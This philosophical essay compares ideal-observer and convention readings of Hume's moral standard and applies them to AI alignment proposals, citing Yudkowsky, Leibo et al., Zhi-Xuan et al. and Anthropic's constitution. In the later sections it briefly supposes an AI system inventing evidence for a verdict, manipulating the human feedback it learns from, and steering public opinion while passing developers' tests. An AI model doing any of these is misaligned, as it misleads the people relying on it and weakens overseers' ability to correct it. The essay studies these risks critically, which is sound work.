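That modest claim seems right, since a prejudiced community can often pass the test. The monks may approve of their approval of fasting because they think that admiring fasting also pleases God. Slaveholders who never considered the people they enslaved when judging one another's characters will probably not consider them when judging their own habits of judgment. The test uses the same standard as before, so people who applied it badly the first time may do so again.

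Ben-Moshe raises this worry about Hume, drawing on Hilary Kornblith, a philosopher who criticizes the idea that reflection gives our beliefs and standards any special authority. If our reflection is biased, it isn't clear why we should have a reason to endorse whatever survives it. Reflection also won't necessarily bring people to agree, which is what Hume wanted from the general point of view. Ben-Moshe adds that Hume hardly discusses the test of surviving reflection.

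Still, reflection adds something. A villager may never have wondered whether shame is good for unmarried mothers, because she has only asked whether this or that girl is modest. Asking about the practice itself draws her attention to people she had no occasion to think about before, and she could come to see that it does harm even though none of her neighbours has noticed. But she can't discover new facts by reflection alone, and for those she needs other people, preferably some from outside the village.

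### Why corrected responses should count for more

Defenders of the convention reading have to explain how a community's actual responses can be wrong, while ideal observer theorists have to justify replacing those responses with an ideal observer's. David Enoch pressed the second demand in "Why Idealize?" (2005).

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, recounts Enoch's example of a watch. It makes sense to check the battery before you read the time, because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch in good order is a better guide to it. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be correct, and you would have no such reason to change the battery. Similarly, if approval makes a trait a virtue, it is unclear why we should first correct the judge's ignorance and bias.

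An obvious reason to idealize is that the theory then gives better results. Enoch thinks this isn't enough. Philosophers could invent many theories that fit our considered opinions, and a theory that adds idealization only to get the right answers seems rigged.

A more promising answer appeals to how people justify their moral opinions. Ben-Moshe gives the example of someone who claims that a life of solitude is valuable. If we learn that he has no idea what such a life is like, we stop treating him as a competent judge. We already favour informed responses in practice, so it isn't arbitrary for a theory to favour them too.

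Ben-Moshe applies this to the general point of view in four steps:

1. People realize that they are fallible, because they know only part of what someone's character does to those around him, and sympathize unevenly with the people they do know about.
2. They can improve their judgments by learning more and allowing for their biases.
3. This suggests that full and unbiased knowledge is the condition to aim at.
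4. Sympathy with the people in someone's circles constitutes our first assessment of his virtue, so we may assume that sympathy under the ideal conditions constitutes his virtue, and isn't just evidence of it.

The first three steps are persuasive and describe fairly well what a sensible person does after misjudging a colleague. But someone who thinks virtue is independent of our feelings can accept all three, since she also wants to know more and be less biased. The argument against her therefore depends on the fourth step, which is the weakest. A mother's first assessment of a fever may consist only of how hot the child's forehead feels to her hand, but it doesn't follow that the fever consists in how the forehead would feel to an ideal hand.

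Enoch makes a similar complaint about appeals to our practice in general. He thinks the best explanation of why people correct their responses is that they believe, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to get right. Ben-Moshe replies in his paper on Smith that our practice commits us to a standard that doesn't depend on what any person or group happens to approve of, and to the possibility that we might all be wrong, and perhaps always have been. A modest ideal observer satisfies both commitments. A realist will say that people who condemn slavery also mean that it would be wrong whatever any observer felt. Ben-Moshe admits that he can't settle this.

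If someone already accepts Hume's arguments that virtue depends on feeling, Ben-Moshe's answer gives her a good reason to prefer corrected feelings, and she needn't worry that her theory is arbitrary. But it gives the realist little reason to adopt her theory.

Sobel offers a different reason for idealizing. He is defending theories on which what is good for a person depends on what she wants. Someone who wants to find out which ice cream she likes best might rinse her mouth between flavours and make sure that she is equally hungry each time. She isn't trying to detect a favourite that exists independently of her liking. She wants to like or dislike the flavours as they really are, without a lingering taste of toothpaste. Similarly, a desire based on a false idea of something is in a sense not a desire for that thing, but for what the person imagines it to be. (Enoch replied in *Idealizing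 Still Not Off the Hook*.)

Sobel argues for this only about a person's own good, but it carries over naturally to Hume. The people who admired Brutus approved of tyrant-killing as they imagined it, not tyrant-killing with its usual effects. This also helps Sayre-McCord with the three people who agree on a false figure for the magistrate. They coordinate perfectly well with that figure, so their need to coordinate gives them no reason to care that it is false. But they also want to judge strictness, and the strictness they have approved of doesn't exist.

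This reason better explains why judges should know the facts than why they should set their own interests aside. The carter may know exactly what the magistrate's strictness does and still hate him for the fine. To explain why his private hatred shouldn't count, it seems better to return to Hume's own reason, that people who speak from their private positions can't share a standard. The convention reading may therefore need both reasons, one for each requirement.

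None of this would show that a community was wrong if its members knew all the facts, considered everybody, approved of their own approvals, and still admired cruelty. Hume didn't expect to find such a community, because he thought no one is wholly indifferent to other people's suffering. If one did exist, Sayre-McCord would face much the same problem as an ideal observer theorist who gives her observer normal human feelings, since both make virtue depend on what people of some kind would feel. Only a realist could say without hesitation that everyone in the community was wrong.

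### People outside the circle

A community's members may also agree that some people's suffering doesn't matter, or at least that it doesn't matter when they judge one another's characters. Hume builds a version of this into his standard by ignoring the harm an English minister does to France. Critics object that a standard that leaves people out can't be right, however well it works for everyone else.

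Sayre-McCord replies that the critic must explain why outsiders' pleasure matters apart from anyone's sympathy. He is right to put this burden on the critic only if the outsiders are beyond everyone's sympathy, and hardly anyone is. Newton came to feel for the people he had carried in chains. In the *Enquiry*, Hume imagines rational creatures living among us who are too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He says that we wouldn't, strictly speaking, owe them justice, but that humanity would bind us to treat them gently. He adds that Europeans were tempted to imagine that they stood in this position toward the American Indians, and threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". Hume plainly disapproved of the Europeans' conduct, despite the Indians' weakness.

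So the critic can usually point to a sentiment, and then Sayre-McCord has to explain why judges should set it aside. He can't answer that the effects are hard to trace when everyone knows what the minister did to France.

Hume's own defence, that mankind as a whole does better when people attend to their own communities, may be stronger because it counts everybody, including the French. Hume is in effect asking whether our habit of judging statesmen would win approval once we consider its effects on everyone, the test Sayre-McCord found at the end of the *Treatise*.

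If this is how Hume justifies the narrow circle, he has to accept that the facts could show it to be too narrow. Suppose nations that praise their ministers for any gain at their neighbours' expense end up in long wars that leave them all poorer. The English and the French could then see, without consulting an ideal observer, that they had been judging their statesmen by too small a circle.

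## Which reading suits AI systems meant to follow shared human practice

Developers who train an AI system to advise or judge people have to decide whether it should learn to predict the approval people would give if they knew more and were less biased, or the approval they actually give. Some proposals for predicting the better-informed approval take Firth's ideal observer as their model. Proposals for predicting actual approval draw mainly on recent philosophy and social science. They aren't offered as readings of Hume, so the comparison with Sayre-McCord's reading is this report's own, and it holds only in part.

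### Advisers modelled on an ideal observer

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed a program that would help people make moral decisions, which they describe as a version of Firth's observer. It would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, it wouldn't be absolutist, because it would take account of each user's principles and values, so a vegetarian and a butcher might get different advice about the same dinner.

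Giubilini and Savulescu expect the program to help people reach reflective equilibrium, in which a person's general principles fit her judgments about particular cases. This could be good for each person separately, but it lacks most of what Sayre-McCord wanted from a standard. If the neighbour thinks magistrates should be strict and the carter thinks they should be lenient, good advice may improve both their arguments without bringing their views any closer.

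The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted one standard for everybody. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that a very powerful AI should try to do what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we would like to be. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI predicts what an idealized version of us would want, repeats the prediction for humanity as a whole, and picks out the desires that converge.

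Yudkowsky expected the paper to stay current for about a month, then added a note that it had lasted two days. But people who reject the idea still treat it as the main example of its kind. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) and *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) both mention it alongside Firth's theory.

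The grouping is partly fair, since both theories correct people's present opinions for ignorance. But Firth describes his observer in advance, while Yudkowsky starts from actual people and includes their wishes about what sort of people to be. His theory is therefore a little closer to the test of reflective endorsement than to Firth's theory, although he doesn't make the comparison.

LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the proposal: nobody knows how to write such a program, and human values may not converge. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) press the second problem in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They recount Yudkowsky's story of an atheist and a group of religious fundamentalists who each consider what they could say to stop the other from building their own morality into the first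 superintelligent AI. Each side eventually accepts the other's arguments and holds back. Leibo and colleagues think the story treats moral disagreement as a kind of misunderstanding that enough thought would clear up.

That is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, whose definition covers only the wishes that converge. But if few wishes converge, his AI has little to act on, especially where people most need a common standard.

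### Systems that learn what is appropriate

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, reject the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would end up agreeing on a single ethics, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. They argue that people who go on disagreeing manage to live together because they share a sense of what is appropriate. People learn this sense from one another's approval and disapproval, and it varies with the setting. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from an AI system that helps comedians write, but not from one that answers questions about broken printers.

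The 2025 paper turns this into four principles for designing AI systems. Developers should give a system much more information about its setting, let communities adjust its norms, keep updating it from people's feedback, and divide authority over it among many bodies, from individual users to regulators.

Like Sayre-McCord, they think people need common standards for practical reasons, and they don't require these standards to match some independent moral truth. But they mean something different from Hume by "convention". Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, they define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. Hume's convention also requires a sense of common interest. His rowers would stop rowing if it got them nowhere, whereas a custom that helps nobody can still be a convention in Millikan's sense.

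Leibo and colleagues explicitly accept that "appropriate" doesn't map neatly onto "morally good", and give slavery as an example of something people once considered appropriate. So their standard is closer to what people approve of than to what is approvable, and Sayre-McCord thinks a theory of virtue needs the latter.

Their emphasis on settings need not conflict with Hume's claim that we esteem the same qualities in China as in England. A crude joke pleases the comedian who asked for it and annoys the man with the broken printer, so a judge who goes by usual effects can approve of one system's jokes and disapprove of the other's. Some of the variety that Leibo and colleagues describe may therefore come from differences between circles rather than between moral standards. They wouldn't accept this as a full explanation, because they think the content of most norms is largely arbitrary.

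Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find it "far from clear" how anyone could put ideal observer theories or Yudkowsky's proposal into practice. They suggest that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. For example, a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, which they think includes admitting uncertainty about what the user values, leaving hard choices to the user, and perhaps refusing to harm other people.

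Hume's judge also considers people's roles, such as friend or master, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't draw this parallel. Hume's conventions need no negotiation, whereas theirs usually do. Where negotiation is impractical, they would let a system follow norms that people *would* agree to. Somebody then has to predict that agreement, and people may predict it differently, much as they would guess differently about an ideal observer.

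### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic publishes *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long description of the values it wants its AI model Claude to have, and uses it in training. In the January version, the company writes that by good values it means genuine care and the practical wisdom to apply it, not "a fixed set of 'correct' values". In the current text, Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude, which is a claim about the company's own guidance and training, not about ethics.

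Anthropic bases much of what it wants from Claude's conduct on the judgment of people as they are. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a commentary, quotes Anthropic as being more interested in Claude's ethical practice than in its theorizing. Anthropic hopes Claude will act in a way that "many humans across ethical traditions would recognize" as sensible. Ordinary people can apply this test with the feelings they already have, as they can Sayre-McCord's standard, though Anthropic doesn't mention him. The commentary also criticizes the constitution's frequent use of the word "ethics" and questions what it means there.

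But Anthropic doesn't treat present practice as final. *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’* quotes the company's remark that "our collective moral knowledge is still evolving", which implies that people may be wrong about morality now.

Kawall's distinction between a standard and a decision procedure helps explain this combination. The company can leave open what would ultimately make Claude's values good, and look to the good sense of existing people for how Claude should behave in the meantime.

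Before ethics, Anthropic lists the requirement that Claude not undermine appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI. According to the passage in the commentary, the company worries that its attempt to give Claude good enough values will fail. Neither reading of Hume includes an equivalent to this oversight, because his judges correct themselves, by reflection or by talking to one another. A system that had learned the wrong standard would use that standard when it reflected, and might approve of itself just as the monks did.

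### Verdicts people can check

Sayre-McCord's case against the ideal observer depends on people's inability to trace remote effects, which better instruments could change. Suppose an AI system searches every county's records and finds that the thieves the magistrate frightened away did 10 units of harm elsewhere. If the neighbour, the carter and the traveller all accept the figure, they will agree in condemning the magistrate. They can no longer leave out the next county on the ground that effects there are too hard to trace. This is probably the best case for moving toward the ideal reading as AI improves, and it uses Sayre-McCord's own premises.

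But they have to accept the figure, and the carter can't tell a correct −10 from a mistaken or dishonest one. If a second company's system puts the harm at 2, the result favors the magistrate, and each of them can believe whichever system suits him.

Leibo and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Communities differ in what they count as a good argument, and motivated reasoning is hard to spot in a long one. So it is often prudent for outsiders to discount a community's reasoning when they can't follow it, and to discount it more the longer it is. In the earlier paper they discuss a study in which many groups agreed that chatbots should prioritize factual accuracy, but they doubt the groups would have agreed on which statements were facts. People who agree to do whatever an ideal observer would approve of might likewise disagree about what that is.

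People can sometimes check a verdict they could not have reached themselves. Suppose the system supports its figure with a list of forty robberies, and the three judges pick ten at random and write to the victims. If eight of the forty were invented, the chance that all ten would check out is only about 8 per cent, so the judges would probably discover the fabrication. But they wouldn't find out what the system had left off the list, such as the magistrates elsewhere who copied this one's honesty, and they couldn't check a forecast for the next fifty years this way.

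Hume's division of labour between reason and feeling suggests that such a system could sensibly tell people what a trait does and leave them to decide whether they approve of it. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) consider how AI might help with human moral judgments that suffer from ignorance, confusion and bias, using the allocation of kidneys for transplant as a test case. A hospital committee that learned it had overlooked a fact about a patient could check the fact and see whether its opinion changed, but if a system simply announced who should get the kidney, the committee could only trust it or ignore it.

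Putting the facts before a committee won't work for every system. A self-driving car can't do it, and it needs rules that other drivers can predict. The convention reading has the stronger case here, even if the car's estimate of what would be best is more accurate than anyone else's, because other drivers can't see that estimate.

### Learning from a prejudiced practice

A system that learns from existing approval will learn the prejudices in it. Leibo and colleagues cite research showing that women volunteer more often than men for necessary but unrewarding tasks at work, are asked to do them more often, and accept more often. Suppose an office assistant program learns to assign tasks by tracking which requests people accept without complaint. It will keep asking women to take the minutes, and because nobody objects, it will have done nothing wrong by the standard of existing practice.

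A common way of training AI systems carries the same risk. Developers ask people to compare pairs of responses, then train the system to produce more of the kind these raters prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most of the raters don't notice some form of discrimination, the finished system will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest choosing raters from the people the harm affects most directly. When disagreement is serious, developers might even give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

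Leibo and colleagues compare raters to jurors. A developer can write instructions and tell raters to apply them and set aside their own preferences, much as a court tells jurors to apply the law. Hume asks roughly the same of a judge. But this protects people from the raters' prejudices only if the developer's instructions don't contain the same prejudices.

Hume gives some support for choosing raters close to the case, because he asks the judge to consider the people a character actually affects. He wanted judges to sympathize with those people, not to let them decide the verdict, but the office's women could tell a judge things he wouldn't otherwise notice. Distant judges can also make the opposite mistake and object to harmless speech. Leibo and colleagues report that both automated systems and human moderators are more likely to flag posts as offensive if they are written in African American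 English. Posts by drag queens often get high "toxicity" scores because they contain insults that the writers and their friends use affectionately. A moderator who knew how those words usually affect the people they are meant for would not have flagged most of the posts.

An ideal observer theorist can say more simply that an unprejudiced observer who knew the facts would disapprove of the office, whether or not anyone complained. That gives a developer a reason to look for faults in a practice that everybody seems content with. But developers can't collect ratings from an ideal observer. They have to describe her or train a system on the judgments of real people they consider unbiased, and either way their own prejudices can enter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fear "a tyranny of creator values" if one powerful system tried to satisfy everyone's combined preferences. The danger seems at least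 as great for a system that tried to satisfy preferences nobody yet has.

Leibo and colleagues would rather have many systems, each adapted to its own community, so that people could leave a community that tolerated discrimination. They admit that leaving may be too hard for people. The option to leave also doesn't help those who were never members. If a town dislikes foreigners and adapts its assistant to that attitude, the foreigners have no membership to withdraw.

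### When the system changes the practice

AI systems also take part in the practice they learn from. Leibo and colleagues observe that chatbots already push back against requests, try to correct users and judge people whom users ask about. They argue that if enough people read these judgments, the culture's sense of what is appropriate will change. They cite work on a feedback loop in which a biased system and its users strengthen each other's bias. They also expect later models to learn increasingly from text that earlier models helped write, so that norms could diverge from human values, though most of their account is prediction rather than measurement.

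The change could be large even if the system is never far wrong. In an invented example, 40 people in every 100 disapprove of some habit, but the system always talks as if 2 more did. Each year people move a tenth of the way toward the opinion they hear from it, and the system then learns from the new state of opinion and adds its 2 again. If *p* is the number who disapprove, *b* the system's error and *k* the fraction of the gap that people close each year, then

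*p*(next year) = *p*(this year) + *k* × *b* = *p*(this year) + 0.1 × 2.

Disapproval rises by 0.2 points a year, from 40 to 50 over fifty years. Yet each year the system is within 2 points of what people think, so a developer who tested it against current practice would find it nearly accurate every time.

This is awkward for the convention reading, because the townspeople still have a standard they can share, and they may well endorse it when they reflect. The change in their opinions doesn't by itself show that something went wrong, since John Newton's opinions about Africans also changed, and for the better. But Newton had learned something about the people he was judging, while nobody in the example has learned anything about the habit. Sayre-McCord could say that people who merely absorb a system's tone haven't taken up the general point of view, since they haven't considered how the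 habit affects anyone. An ideal observer theorist could say more simply that the observer's response to the habit never changed, but neither answer would help the developer notice the drift.

Leibo and colleagues consider the possibility that AI systems become powerful enough to manipulate the feedback they learn from, and propose that people design decentralized feedback mechanisms that grow stronger when something tries to manipulate them. This sets a requirement for a solution without explaining how to build one. Having many systems would help if they had different biases, so that their errors cancelled out. But in the earlier paper the same researchers imagine communities adapting copies of a single base model, and the copies could all inherit the same bias.

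It would probably help more to keep a record of what people thought before they used the system, or to compare users with people who don't use it. A difference would give people a reason to ask what had changed users' minds, though it wouldn't prove that the system had misled anyone. Comparing users with non-users gets harder as more people use AI.

### Whose practice counts

Near the end of their paper, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if AI systems are to follow standards "we would collectively endorse", someone needs to make sure that a "we" exists. Yudkowsky's definition also refers to a "we".

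Leibo and colleagues run into the problem when they consider an extremist network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. The company that supplied the underlying model could forbid this, but it would then be overriding the community's norms with its own. Leibo and colleagues think the right response will depend on the circumstances and the law, and they expect people to debate the question for a long time. Anyone who starts from shared practice has to explain which practices may override others, and can't do so just by showing that people share them.

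Hume's circle provides part of an answer by identifying whose interests a judge should consider. But the circle is wider for people in higher positions. An AI system that advises millions of people is more like a statesman than a neighbour, and a judge would have to consider all of those people and perhaps everyone they deal with. He could no longer rely on what he knew from living nearby, which was the main advantage of a narrow circle. The circle of a tutoring program for one village school is small enough for the village to know fairly well. Accessibility is therefore a reason to prefer smaller, specialized systems, which Leibo and colleagues prefer on other grounds.

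A developer who knows whose interests matter still has to decide whose feelings should settle a moral question. Suppose two districts share a hospital, and the hospital's AI system advises nurses on what to tell dying patients. People in one district think kindness requires telling the truth, and people in the other think it requires giving hope. Both groups care about the patient's good and know what usually happens to patients who are told. The system can follow each district's practice for its own patients, but it can't follow both when a nurse has to speak to a husband and wife from different districts together. An ideal observer would give the nurse a single answer if human nature favoured one, but the districts' disagreement is some evidence that it doesn't.
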